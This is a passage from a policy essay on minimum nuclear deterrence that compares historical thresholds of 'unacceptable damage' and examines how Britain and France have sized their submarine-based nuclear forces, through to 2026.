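| Germany | 20 | 33 |
| France | 14 | 25 |
| Italy | 14 | 21 |
| Spain | 10 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 19 |
| Canada | 7 | 11 |
| Iran | 16 | 10 |
| Iraq | 5 | 4 |
| North Korea | 6 | 4 |
| Syria | 4 | 2 |
| Libya | 1 | 2 |

These counts are for delivered warheads. If only 36 per cent of a force gets through, as in the earlier worked example, a state would need to own about 142 warheads to deliver the 51 for Russia. The counts are low partly because of the fire model and partly because the break-up of the Soviet Union left Russia with far fewer people to threaten.

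McKinzie and colleagues concluded that the United States could safely cut its strategic arsenal to a few hundred survivable warheads. Their calculation is good evidence that McNamara's standard never required thousands. But it assumes the standard is right, and the table shows how odd it is to apply the same fraction to every country. By this rule, deterring China requires threatening about 240 times as many deaths as deterring Libya. Nobody has given a reason to think that Chinese leaders would accept the loss of 100 million people because it was only 8 per cent of the population.

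### Rival thresholds

Other writers have proposed thresholds from one warhead to several hundred. In 1961, Glenn Snyder asked whether the prospect of losing ten cities, or fifty, would deter the Soviets. He answered that no one knew, but guessed that the true figure was closer to ten than to two or fifty. Keith Payne, a critic of minimum deterrence, quotes Snyder in *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (2016) to show how little basis such estimates have.

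The armed services had their own figures. General Maxwell Taylor, who had recently retired as the Army's chief of staff, thought a few hundred reliable missiles and a shrinking bomber force would be enough. In 1959 the Navy spoke of targeting 100 to 200 Soviet population centres. Both services wanted money that was going to the Air Force, which wanted thousands of missiles. Each service's estimate of what would deter the Soviet Union matched its budget interests fairly closely.

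Payne also cites a 2007 proposal by the physicist Sidney Drell and the former diplomat James Goodby for a force of 400 to 500 warheads. They based this number on a list of what Russia would need for its industry to recover, such as the main nodes of the electricity grid, the air, road and rail networks and the large industrial sites. Their list is longer than a list of big cities, so their number is higher than Snyder's. Forsyth and colleagues settled on 311 weapons in 2010 because, they said, no state could withstand that sort of punishment and no leader would risk it. That is the size of the force before an attack. They assume half of it would survive, which would leave about 155 weapons to retaliate.

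Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that any state able to set off one nuclear weapon in an American city may be able to deter the United States. He borrows a method from economics, which infers what people want from what they buy, and applies it to American security policy. The United States helped install radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union and placed about 1,400 more at its own ports. It also spent heavily on defences against small numbers of missiles, and it invaded Iraq partly for fear that Iraq might build a nuclear bomb.

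He finds support in Bundy, who thought that a decision bringing one hydrogen bomb down on one city of one's own country "would be recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder". Bundy said that analysts who discussed acceptable losses in the tens of millions were living in an unreal world, and he may have had some of his former colleagues in mind. McNamara acknowledged in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared for the 1968 budget, that Soviet planners might think their deterrent unsatisfactory if it could kill fewer than 10 per cent of Americans, or just under 20 million people.

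Boyd considers the objection that leaders defending a vital interest might run a risk they would never run in peacetime. He thinks it implausible that the same people could hold two such different attitudes to a nuclear explosion. The objection is stronger than he allows. Spending on detectors shows only that American leaders think a city is worth more than the detectors cost. Whether the loss of one city would deter them also depends on what they would be fighting for. In the inequality, Boyd has good evidence that *D* is very large for a single city, but *G* varies with the crisis, and a government that feared losing twenty cities by waiting might risk one.

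His argument weakens the American promise to strike first in defense of its allies. Herman Kahn, a strategist best known for asking how a country might survive a nuclear war, held that "credibility depends on being willing to accept the other side's retaliatory blow". If Americans could not bear to lose a single city, an opponent with a handful of missiles would have good reason to doubt that the United States would start a nuclear war to save Europe. The less damage Americans would accept, the smaller the force the Soviet Union needed to deter them.

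| Proposal | How much is enough | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd | One detonation in an American city | The precautions that American leaders take against a single bomb |
| Snyder | Nearer ten cities than two or fifty | Intuition, which he admitted |
| US Navy, 1959 | 100 to 200 population centres | The destruction of Soviet urban life |
| Forsyth and colleagues | 311 weapons owned | The belief that no leader would risk such punishment |
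| McNamara | About 220 to 330 one-megaton warheads delivered | The end of Soviet society, and diminishing returns |
| Drell and Goodby | 400 to 500 warheads | A list of sites that Russian industry would need in order to recover |

Some of these figures count cities, some count warheads delivered and some count warheads owned, so the range is narrower than it looks. Destroying ten cities could require 50 warheads or more, allowing for losses and for cities too big to destroy with one. The figures also concern different opponents, and Boyd's evidence about American leaders is of little use for judging Soviet ones. But the disagreement is real, since Snyder and McNamara were both writing about the Soviet leadership in the early 1960s and McNamara's figure is more than twenty times Snyder's.

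### What would count as evidence

Each threshold combines a claim about how much destruction retaliation would cause with a claim that this would deter the opponent. Researchers can check the destruction, though only to within a factor of six for the Minuteman attack on Russia, but they have no direct way to check whether it would deter the opponent. If a state with 300 survivable warheads goes unattacked for decades, deterring its opponent may have taken all 300, three may have been enough, or the opponent may never have wanted to attack. The record would look the same in each case. An attack would be more informative, but the attacker might have accepted the damage or might have expected the retaliation to fail.

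Asking an opponent's leaders how much damage they would find unacceptable would not settle the question. They have reason to exaggerate what they can endure, and they may not know the answer until a crisis forces them to find it. Britain and France faced the same Soviet government as the United States but planned for much less damage than McNamara did. They may have judged Soviet values differently, or they may have settled for what they could afford.

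Payne takes this uncertainty as a reason for a larger and more varied force. He argues that no one knows the minimum, and that it would change with the opponent and the circumstances even if someone did, so a prudent government should hold more than the minimum might be. He concedes that his own approach also involves speculation. But extra weapons aimed at the opponent's forces also give a frightened opponent more reason to strike first. His advice also sets no upper limit, since a government that can't know the minimum can't know when it has a safe margin above it. McNamara had the same difficulty when he asked Kaufmann for a ceiling.

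## Britain: one submarine on patrol

Britain relies on one type of nuclear weapon, the Trident ballistic missile, and for most of the year it has one submarine at sea to fire it. According to SIPRI, no other nuclear-armed state depends on only one type. A surprise attack on Britain's submarine ports would leave only that submarine to retaliate, so Britain is a good test of how small a survivable force can be.

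### Four boats to keep one at sea

The Royal Navy has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol since 1969, a policy known as continuous at-sea deterrence. Four Vanguard-class boats share the patrols. Nukewatch UK's *Royal Navy Vanguard class nuclear armed submarine movements* (2026), a note by campaigners who monitor the submarines, describes the usual rotation, in which one boat is on patrol, another is in a long refit at Devonport in south-west England, and the other two are normally at Faslane in Scotland. A boat that has just returned needs several months of repairs, and its crew starts preparing about a month before the next patrol. SIPRI expects that the Navy could send both Faslane boats to sea in a crisis.

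According to *Britain's Strategic Nuclear Force* (1980), the Ministry of Defence paper explaining why the government was buying Trident, three boats could guarantee one on patrol for only a few years. Five could keep two on patrol. A fifth boat would have added no more than 15 per cent to the cost, because bases and support cost much the same for four boats or five, but that was still about £600 million.

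Britain planned to build five submarines for Polaris, the American missile it used before Trident. Freedman (2021) recounts in *The UK Nuclear Warhead Stockpile* that a Labour government cut the fifth in 1964. When the Navy asked for five again, a Treasury official replied that "the bigger the force, the larger the white elephant", and the government bought four.

### What one boat can deliver

The UK government stated in its 2015 defence review that each submarine on patrol would carry 40 warheads on no more than eight missiles. According to Freedman, the limit fell from 96 warheads in 1993 to 48 in 1998 and 40 in 2010. The Vanguard boats have 16 missile tubes, so at least half are empty.

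If 80 per cent of the warheads work and 90 per cent of those get through defences, as in the earlier worked example, a surviving boat delivers about 29 of its 40 warheads. Each missile carries about five warheads, so each missile failure loses about five. British planners made similar assumptions about Polaris. In 1965 they expected 13 of a boat's 16 missiles to reach their targets, and a 1967 study assumed that 75 per cent would work. Using 75 per cent instead of 80 in the example would lower the 29 to 27.

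Twenty-nine warheads are far fewer than the 51 larger ones that McKinzie and colleagues calculated would be needed to threaten a quarter of Russia's people. But they are probably enough to destroy ten or so cities, and Snyder guessed that the threat of losing that many would deter the Soviet Union.

### From breakdown to the Moscow criterion

Britain's first estimates of how much damage it needed to threaten were far higher. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) reconstructs them from declassified files. Ainslie worked for the Scottish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and opposed the weapons, but he quotes the officials at length.

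In the late 1950s a military research group called JIGSAW studied how countries had held up under bombing in the Second World War. It concluded that a society would stop functioning, which it called breakdown, when an attack affected half of the whole population or three-quarters of city dwellers. Many of those affected would be neither dead nor injured. The group estimated that affecting half of Soviet city dwellers would take 100 to 200 one-megaton warheads, and affecting three-quarters would take 300 to 500.

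A committee on the future of the British force looked for a middle course between these figures and the common view that no sensible Soviet government would trade Moscow for any conquest. It picked 40 cities, and JIGSAW calculated that attacking them would take 44 one-megaton warheads and kill 38 million people. The committee's chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought the number arbitrary and suggested ten. The Royal Air Force considered ten too few, the Treasury wanted a low number to save money, and ministers settled on 15.

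In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, judged that losing 20 major cities would be unacceptable to Soviet leaders, but that the certain loss of their five largest might also put them "at an unacceptable disadvantage in relation to the United States". Officials called the five-city standard the Moscow criterion, because Moscow was one of the five. Under this standard, the damage *D* from a small British strike includes whatever the Americans could do to a crippled Soviet Union afterwards. *D* would be much smaller if the United States had already been destroyed.

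These standards suited the force Britain was about to buy. One Polaris boat could destroy Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities, and two boats could destroy about 20. Michael Quinlan, the official who drafted the 1980 paper on Trident, later admitted that planners in the early years had mostly worked out what the force could do and then asked whether that was enough. The five-city standard is therefore poor evidence of what would have deterred the Soviet Union.

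### Chevaline

The Soviet Union then built missile defences around its capital. In 1972 the British chiefs of staff argued that Soviet leaders had shown what they valued most by choosing what to defend, so a force that could get through those defences could inflict unacceptable damage. From then on the Moscow criterion meant the ability to penetrate Moscow's defences. The chiefs were inferring values from spending, as Boyd did with American radiation detectors. The defences were good evidence that Soviet leaders prized Moscow, but not that they could bear to lose Kiev or Leningrad.

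A 1973 assessment put the chance of getting 12 Polaris warheads through at between 45 and 88 per cent. Britain responded with Chevaline, an upgrade that released decoys alongside the warheads to overwhelm the interceptors. According to the National Security Archive, one of Henry Kissinger's aides wrote that the British wanted to be sure of reaching Moscow in "an extreme 'go it alone scenario'". The Americans had doubts about the design. *Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Reading Room*, an annotated list of documents, summarizes a 1973 memorandum in which a modern radar was expected to halve Chevaline's effectiveness.

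Chevaline did not enter service until 1982. From 1976 the Ministry of Defence could no longer count on hitting Moscow with a single boat in the Atlantic, so it planned to attack five or ten other cities whenever only one boat was at sea. Quinlan thought this tolerable for a few years because the Soviet Union would know that an improvement was coming. Nobody attacked Britain during those years, but Soviet leaders may not have known that the targets had changed.

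### The Duff-Mason options

In October 1977 the Chancellor, Denis Healey, and the Foreign Secretary, David Owen, questioned whether Britain needed to be able to destroy Moscow. Prime Minister James Callaghan agreed to a study, which officials led by Sir Antony Duff turned into an examination of what the successor to Polaris should be able to destroy. Ronald Mason, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist, compared the possible weapons.

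Duff's group defined the breakdown of a city as severe damage to 40 per cent of its buildings, which would kill at least 40 per cent of the people at once and seriously injure another 15 per cent. The group drew up four sets of targets. The table gives the number of boats each set would require at sea if the boats carried Trident C4, the version the Americans were then introducing.

| Targets | Boats needed at sea | Officials' judgment |
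|---|---|---|
| Soviet command centres in and around Moscow, including bunkers | Two | The surest deterrent |
| Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities | One (some defence staff thought two) | Adequate |
| Ten cities, leaving out Moscow | One | Adequate, but less certain |
| Thirty targets outside Moscow, with one warhead on each | One | Adequate to Duff's group, too little for the defence staff |

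The conclusion that any of these options would be adequate embarrassed the ministry, because two of them left out Moscow and Chevaline was meant to hit Moscow. Officials persuaded Callaghan to keep the study from Owen and Healey for six months. During that time, Callaghan approved another year of Chevaline spending without consulting them.

The attack on command centres needed about twice as many warheads as any other option. The warheads would have had to explode at ground level to destroy bunkers, so with the added fallout the attack would probably have killed at least as many people in Moscow as an attack on the city itself. It would have taken 27 or 28 missiles, more than one boat could carry, so it became an argument for a fleet of five. Richard Mottram, an official at the ministry, pointed out that the existing missiles could not hit the bunkers either, and wrote "Does Polaris deter?"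 on a draft.

Margaret Thatcher's ministers chose Trident in December 1979. According to Mason, they never specifically considered which of the damage standards would be enough. In 1982 they switched to the more accurate Trident D5, mainly to keep the same missile as the US Navy. Mason had calculated that one D5 warhead could destroy a bunker that would take four C4 warheads to destroy.

### What Britain was worth to Moscow

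Duff's group had two tests for unacceptable damage. The first repeated the 1962 argument that the Soviet Union would fear falling behind its rivals, and added China to the United States as a rival. The second asked whether the destruction would "outweigh the benefits from removing the UK from the international scene" or from seizing its resources. Because those benefits were limited, a limited threat could protect Britain. French strategists based their theory of proportional deterrence on the same idea.

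Suppose Soviet leaders valued the conquest of Britain at 10 units and their four most important cities at 100. To deter them, retaliation against those cities would need more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving. If the prize were the whole of Western Europe, worth perhaps 60 units, the chance would have to exceed 60 per cent.

Owen took the argument furthest. He doubted that the Soviet Union would risk even one major city "for the limited prize of an attack on Britain alone", and proposed a standard of one million deaths. Quinlan replied by citing Soviet losses in the Second World War, as Wohlstetter and Rowen had, and noted that Duff's options were about ten times as destructive as Owen's. But the Soviet Union suffered those losses while fighting for its existence, so they are weak evidence of what losses its leaders would accept in order to attack Britain.

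Quinlan also doubted, in a letter reported in Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'*, that Moscow would expect a country to choose "incineration rather than subjugation" in order to inflict such a modest strike. This is a fair worry if the threat is conquest by conventional forces, but threatening ten million deaths does not obviously solve it, since Britain would be incinerated either way. If the Soviet Union had already destroyed British cities with nuclear weapons, Britain would have much less to lose by retaliating. Callaghan and his colleagues sided partly with Owen. In December 1978 they called Duff's options "unnecessarily exacting" and thought fewer than ten cities, without Moscow, might be enough.

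The argument is weaker when Britain is protecting more than itself. In 1980 the government justified Trident by arguing that Soviet leaders might one day doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for Europe, and that a second, independent force in NATO would make them hesitate. The damage Britain threatened then had to outweigh a prize much larger than Britain. Hermann Bondi, the ministry's chief scientist before Mason, thought in 1971 that a threat to Riga or Odessa might protect Britain, but that protecting Germany without American help required a threat to Moscow. One colleague asked whether Bondi would want to tell the French that Britain had planned for "a 50% chance of destroying Riga".

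### The cap of 260

The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* raised the ceiling on the stockpile to 260 warheads and dropped a plan to reduce it to 180 by the mid-2020s. The government also stopped publishing how many warheads were available for operations and how many warheads and missiles each boat carried, arguing that secrecy would complicate an attacker's calculations. *Going Ballistic*, from the London defence institute RUSI, called this the most significant change in Britain's nuclear posture in at least two decades.

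SIPRI estimates that the stockpile had stayed at about 225 warheads throughout the previous decade, so the real increase to 260 would be only about 16 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021) noted that the government described 260 as "a ceiling, not a target". Freedman suspects that ministers gave up on reducing the stockpile to 180 partly because dismantling warheads had proved difficult or expensive.

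The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, cited Russia's heavy investment in missile defences as another reason. The same problem had led to Chevaline, but Britain could now add real warheads instead of decoys. The Dreadnought class, which will replace the Vanguards, will have eight missile tubes per boat. At eight warheads per missile, the most that Freedman gives for the D5, a boat could carry 64. At the same 80 and 90 per cent rates, it would deliver about 46 instead of 29. Arming three boats this way would take 192 warheads, which is within the new ceiling but more than the 180 in the old plan.

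Kristensen and Korda do not think the stockpile grew in 2025. The government's Strategic Defence Review that year kept the figures secret, so outsiders would struggle to confirm an increase. The government also announced plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, under which allied aircraft would carry American bombs. The aircraft will add little to Britain's own survivable force, since they will share one known airbase and the United States will control the weapons.

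### A single point of failure

An attacker trying to disarm Britain could usually find three of the four submarines in port and would have to hunt for only one. If that boat sank or broke down when it was needed, Britain might have nothing left to fire. The Ministry of Defence acknowledged the danger in 1980, when it described a fifth boat as insurance against an accident or improvements in Soviet submarine hunting.

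The attacker also has to be confident that it has sunk the boat. If Moscow thought the boat had even a one-in-five chance of surviving and firing, an attack would make sense only if the gain exceeded a fifth of the damage the boat's missiles would do. Sinking the boat before the main attack might alert Britain and give another submarine time to sail. Submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, which would be reckless for missiles in silos but adds little risk when the boat is hidden.

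The ministry shared Wohlstetter and Rowen's worry that an enemy could find a boat once it began firing, so it wanted the boat to launch all its missiles within minutes. It objected to the cruise missiles that Owen preferred partly because a submarine would need several hours to launch them through its torpedo tubes. Having only one boat at sea also makes a small nuclear strike awkward because, as Freedman notes, Britain would have to be sure the boat still had missiles for its main task.

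Keeping even one boat on patrol has become harder. HMS *Vengeance* returned to Faslane on 15 November 2026 after 217 days at sea, a figure that analysts worked out from sightings of the boat and that the ministry has not confirmed (Fakti, *British Submarine Carrying Trident Missiles Sets Record*, 2026). *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that its relief had turned back with a fault, which extended the patrol by at least a week. Geekweek's *Okręt podwodny klasy Vanguard wrócił do bazy. Pobił rekord w zanurzeniu* lists earlier long patrols of 195 days in 2023, 201 in 2024, 204 in 2025 and 205 earlier in 2026. Polaris boats rarely stayed out for more than 70 days.

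Long patrols partly help the Navy cope with slow repairs. When only two boats are fit to sail, each is in port for as long as the other is at sea, so extending patrols from three months to seven gives the Navy four more months to repair a boat and prepare its crew. But longer patrols also wear out the boats and their crews, and leave the Navy dependent on one vessel for longer. Photographs show that *Vengeance* had lost some of the tiles that help hide it from sonar, but not how much easier it had become to detect.

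The patrols have nevertheless continued without an acknowledged break for 57 years. UA.News' *HMS Vengeance completes record 217-day underwater patrol* reports that the government has announced a £26 billion plan for the naval bases, and that the head of the Navy wants faster maintenance. Mediafax's *Un submarin nuclear a petrecut 217 de zile în adâncuri* (2026) estimates that the boats will probably serve for about 40 years, rather than the roughly 25 their designers planned, because the first Dreadnought is not due until around 2032.

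Britain also depends on the United States for its missiles. It owns a share of a common pool at King's Bay in Georgia, and Freedman says that share had fallen to 50 missiles by 2006 after test firings. Kristensen and Korda report that President Trump's unpredictability raised significant concerns about the partnership in 2025. The British government maintains that only the prime minister can authorize a launch, and a boat already at sea has its missiles aboard, so an American refusal to help would not stop it from retaliating. The refusal would weaken the force later, when the missiles needed servicing or replacement. In 1980 the ministry rejected building British ballistic missiles because it would be very expensive and take a long time.

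## France: damage in proportion to the stake

When Britain was choosing a successor to Polaris, Duff's group asked what the country was worth to Moscow. French strategists had built a theory on the same question about twenty years earlier.

Pierre-Marie Gallois, a French air force colonel at NATO's military headquarters, did the most to popularize the theory. On 2 April 1956 he took secret NATO papers to a Paris hotel and discussed nuclear strategy with Charles de Gaulle, who was then out of power. De Gaulle concluded that France needed only enough weapons to "tear an arm" off an aggressor. He returned to office in 1958, and France tested its first bomb in 1960, the year Gallois published *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire*.

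### The strong and the weak

French writers call the theory proportional deterrence, or deterrence of the strong by the weak. It runs as follows:

1. An attacker can gain no more from France than France is worth to it.
2. A few dozen thermonuclear warheads on cities would cost even a superpower more than that.
3. Enough French weapons would survive an attack and get through.
4. France would use them, because its own existence would be at stake.
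5. Therefore a small French force is enough to deter an attack on France.

The French argument does not depend on the size of the attacker's arsenal. De Gaulle explained why in 1964, saying that "a man and a country can only die but once".

Gallois wrote in 1960 that the destruction France threatened had to at least cancel the benefits the aggressor expected. Such a threat is enough only if retaliation is certain, and despite its name, proportional deterrence soon came to mean threatening far more damage than the prize was worth. By 1961 Gallois was calling the damage "incommensurable" with the gain, and the government's 1972 defence White Paper required a risk out of proportion to the stake.

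Gallois thought that no country would accept its own destruction to save another. He therefore distrusted the American promise to defend Europe once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, but thought a French threat to defend France was believable. That threat is harder to believe against an invading army that has not used nuclear weapons, because if France replied by destroying Soviet cities, the Soviet Union could destroy France. French strategists accepted this, and some added that Moscow might hold back because "one does not destroy the prize". But a government that had just lost its largest cities would probably no longer care about the prize. Gallois argued more convincingly that the punishment was so large that even a small chance of it would deter an invasion.

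### France alone, and France in a war for Europe

Suppose Soviet leaders value the conquest of France at 15 units and the loss of their 20 largest cities at 150. French retaliation against those cities would then deter an attack on France alone if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding.

Such an attack is hard to imagine, because a Soviet army would have to cross West Germany and fight the Americans there. Even some of the theory's supporters doubted that it would work if France faced the Soviet Union alone. They included Lucien Poirier, a colonel who helped write the doctrine in the 1960s, and General Guy Méry, the chief of the defence staff in the late 1970s. Méry argued in 1977 that the damage France could do would leave either superpower badly placed against the other. British intelligence had said much the same in 1962. On this view, a good part of *D* came from the United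 States, even though France built its force to avoid relying on the Americans.

A Soviet first strike on France alone would also have had to destroy 18 missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion, in the south-east. At two warheads per silo, that meant 36 nuclear explosions on French soil. French strategists argued that no president could then doubt that the country's existence was at stake, so the silos made retaliation more likely even if none of the missiles survived. The argument is reasonable, but they thought of it afterwards, as France had built the missiles as a stopgap until its submarines were ready.

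The theory does less well in a war for Europe, because the value of France, which limits what the Soviet Union could gain by taking it, would depend on the wider war. France has the Atlantic ports where American reinforcements could land, so capturing it might decide whether the Soviet Union kept West Germany. If that raised the value of France from 15 to 60, retaliation would need a better than 40 per cent chance of arriving to deter an attack. If American weapons had already destroyed half of what the French were threatening, it would need a better than 80 per cent chance.

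Gallois would have limited the threat to protecting France itself, but de Gaulle's secret instructions of 1964 stated that France should feel threatened as soon as an enemy entered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands or Luxembourg. The damage France threatened then had to outweigh the gain of most of Western Europe, and France would have had to risk destruction before anyone had invaded it. In private, de Gaulle hoped that a French nuclear strike would drag in the United States. He compared France to a man carrying a lighter through an ammunition depot, who would be the first to blow up but would take everyone nearby with him. If Moscow believed that the United States would be drawn in, it had to count American retaliation as part of *D*. But Washington would have had a strong reason to tell Moscow that the United States had no part in the French attack.

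### One warning shot

In the 1970s France deployed short-range nuclear missiles called Pluton with its army. Ministers sometimes described them as battlefield weapons and sometimes as a way to test the enemy's intentions. From 1976 they increasingly described using them once, as a "final warning" just before the attack on Soviet cities. Kristensen, Korda and Johns (2023) describe the current version of this warning as a limited strike meant to show an adversary that it had crossed a line and to re-establish deterrence.

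France's nuclear warning is meant to raise *p*. An attacker may believe that French submarines would survive but doubt that the president would ever order them to fire. That threat is easier to believe once the president has used one nuclear weapon, and the attacker still has a reason to stop because its cities are intact. French doctrine allows only one warning because a series of small strikes would become a nuclear battle, which France would expect to lose. France can deliver the warning by aircraft without revealing a submarine. About 50 of its 290 warheads are not assigned to submarines.

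The warning goes beyond minimum deterrence as Burke understood it, because France might use nuclear weapons first against an invader that had used none. The warning could also fail, because the attacker might take one small strike as a sign that the president was reluctant to order a large one, or might fire a single weapon back. The president would then face the original decision again, with less time.

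### From populations to centres of power

French leaders described the damage they wanted to threaten in several ways.

| Date | Leader | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | De Gaulle | About half of the Soviet economy |
| 1962 | De Gaulle | 25 to 50 per cent of the adversary's population |
| 1963 | De Gaulle | As many Russians as there were French people |
| Late 1970s | Valéry Giscard d'Estaing | 40 per cent of the Soviet economy west of the Urals, and the disruption of the leadership |
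| 2001 | Jacques Chirac | The opponent's "centres of power" |

The 1963 standard fits Gallois's theory badly because it measures what France would lose, while the theory depends on what the attacker would gain. Killing 48 million French people would not have been worth 48 million Russian lives to Moscow.

France could not meet any of de Gaulle's standards while he was in office. Its force in the mid-1960s was 36 Mirage IV bombers, each with a bomb of about 60 kilotons, on airfields the Soviet Union could attack. Poirier estimated that by 1970 France had an even chance of killing 14 to 18 million people. *Unfit for purpose*, a reassessment of French nuclear policy from 1956 to 1974, concludes that the way France bought and deployed these weapons fits neither a precise grand design nor the requirements of strategic rationality. De Gaulle might not have minded, since he told his defence council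 in 1960 that the force was a political weapon and that technical precision was not essential.

By 1981 France had 64 submarine missiles and 18 missiles in silos, each with a one-megaton warhead. According to American estimates from 1974, about 85 such warheads could destroy the 50 main Soviet cities, which had 46 million inhabitants and 40 to 50 per cent of Soviet industry. If all 82 French warheads had reached their targets, they could have threatened nearly as many people as lived in France and come close to McNamara's standard. But the silos were unlikely to survive a first strike. Even if all 64 submarine missiles had been at sea, the 80 and 90 per cent rates used earlier imply that only about 46 would have arrived. That was enough to destroy the ten largest cities, which required 31 warheads, but fewer than the 57 needed to destroy 30.

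Giscard, president from 1974 to 1981, later said he had refused to set a target as a percentage of the Soviet population. His advisers worried that the Soviet Union would evacuate or defend its cities, and a 1980 parliamentary report expressed doubt that Soviet leaders cared enough about their people for the threat to work. Economic targets also suited the new multiple-warhead missiles France was planning, because extra warheads destroy industry more efficiently than they kill people. It is unclear how much the war plans changed. Giscard also said after leaving office that France had sized its forces to threaten a population equal to its own.

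The phrase "centres of power" appears in nearly every presidential speech on deterrence from 2001 to 2020, according to Fayet's *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (2026), an analysis for the French Institute of International Relations. Threatening centres of power answers Payne's objection that some leaders care more about their own rule than about their population. But it would not necessarily save many lives, because governments tend to be in large cities, as Duff's group found when it considered Moscow's command centres.

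### Strict sufficiency

French officials began to speak of "sufficiency" in the late 1970s. They meant that France needed neither overkill nor parity, since a state that does not plan to destroy its opponent's weapons need not match them. Fayet dates the phrase "strict sufficiency" to a 2008 speech by President Nicolas Sarkozy. The phrase means having no more warheads than France needs to do the damage it threatens.

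The number of warheads France needs depends on its opponents and their defences. Suppose it wants to deliver 50 warheads from submarines that have survived an attack. If 80 per cent work and 90 per cent of those get through, it needs about 70 on board. If better missile defences let only 60 per cent through, it needs about 105. If it also has to deter two opponents at once and keep a separate reserve for each, it needs about 210, three times the original number, to threaten each opponent with the same damage.

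Money has also always affected how much force France considers enough. De Gaulle said in 1962 that the force should be proportionate to France's means as well as its needs. In 1967 he wanted seven or eight missile submarines and a force able to strike any major power in the world by 1980. The government decided that intercontinental missiles were too expensive, and in 1981 France had five submarines.

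### The speech at Île Longue

In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* calls it the first increase since 1992. Macron's four reasons were improvements in competitors' defences, the rise of regional powers, possible coordination among adversaries, and the risks of proliferation.

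He did not give a number, and said France would stop publishing figures for its arsenal to cut short speculation. *French nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) had put the total at about 370, including some 80 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Fayet notes that France can recycle fissile material from old warheads, and that the armed forces minister suggested the new warheads would be ready around 2030. France could put more warheads on each submarine missile or build more cruise missiles for its aircraft. It has not announced more submarines or aircraft.

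Macron also announced "forward deterrence", a plan to involve Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark more closely in French deterrence. Allies could take part in French nuclear exercises, and France could temporarily send parts of its strategic air force to their territory. He said that spreading aircraft across the continent like an "archipelago" would complicate an enemy's calculations, much as submarines do. OSW, a Polish research centre, reports in *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) that France does not plan to station nuclear weapons abroad. Fayet, who interviewed French officials, says a nuclear-armed aircraft might go on alert in an allied country, but France would not store weapons there permanently.

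The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons. Macron refused to give allies a firm guarantee, arguing that it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. He also kept the single warning shot. But he suggested that a threat to the survival of France's closest partners would affect France's vital interests. This brings back de Gaulle's problem of deterring an attacker who could gain much more than France itself. Protecting allies may be a reason for more warheads, although Fayet notes that French officials have always denied the connection.

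### Abandoned or recalculated?

The speech did not mention strict sufficiency, unacceptable damage or centres of power. Fayet thinks the spirit of strict sufficiency survives, because Macron said France keeps only what its deterrent needs to be effective, but she also links the phrase's absence to the larger arsenal. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) calls the speech Gaullist policy updated for a more unstable world. Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, thinks it marks a turning point but leaves the Gaullist foundations in place. But Marc Finaud, vice president of the French disarmament group IDN, calls the speech a clear retreat from the doctrine of de Gaulle and Mitterrand.

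Better missile defences and cooperation between Russia and China would justify more warheads even under strict sufficiency, as the example of 70 and 210 shows. But Macron also said that France's newest submarine warhead was designed to penetrate all defences, and that one submarine carried almost a thousand times the power of the first atomic bombs. If both claims are true, it is harder to see why the existing force was too small. He may have been thinking of future defences, since warheads last for decades.

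The damage France threatens also seems to have grown. Macron said that no state, however vast, would recover from a French attack, and that any "combination of adversaries" must be certain of this. Gallois asked only that the damage outweigh what the attacker could gain from France. Damage from which no state could recover is closer to McNamara's standard, which made *D* so large that *G* no longer mattered. Based on McKinzie and colleagues' figures, meeting McNamara's rule of a quarter of the population would take 419 delivered warheads for Russia and China together, far more than France owns. Macron did not endorse that rule, and he may have exaggerated for effect. If he meant what he said, France has raised its standard as well as recalculated the number of warheads needed to meet it.

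France no longer publishes a limit on its warheads, as Britain still does with its ceiling of 260, so outsiders cannot check whether France is adding only as many as the new defences require. France has therefore given up the best evidence for its claim to restraint. Fayet thinks the secrecy may add to an adversary's doubts and leave France more room in future arms control talks, but that France has also given up a moral advantage over less open states.

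## Uncertainty about what survives as a substitute for numbers

Secrecy like France's can help protect a small force, because an attacker trying to disarm its opponent has to destroy every weapon that could hit back, and even one that escapes may destroy a city. The defender can therefore deter the attack without being sure that its weapons would survive, as long as the attacker is not sure of destroying them all.

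Devin Hagerty, a political scientist writing about a 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, called this doubt "first strike uncertainty". Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, a study of Chinese strategy, quotes Hagerty's view that "a seed of doubt" in the minds of the attacker's leaders is enough. Wu treats the doubt as the probability that a state that strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation, which is *p* in the inequality *p* × *D* > *G*.

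McGeorge Bundy had made a related argument in a June 1983 New York Review of Books essay on the American Catholic bishops' letter about war and peace. He thought that nuclear war would remain "an overwhelmingly unattractive proposition" as long as no leader could believe he could disarm the other side completely. Strategists call this existential deterrence, because the caution comes from the weapons' existence and hardly depends on the balance of numbers or the details of war plans. Bundy was writing about two superpowers whose forces he assumed would survive. The historian Marc Trachtenberg later dropped that condition and argued that the mere existence of nuclear forces makes states more careful. His version is much harder to defend for a state with a few missiles that an enemy can see.

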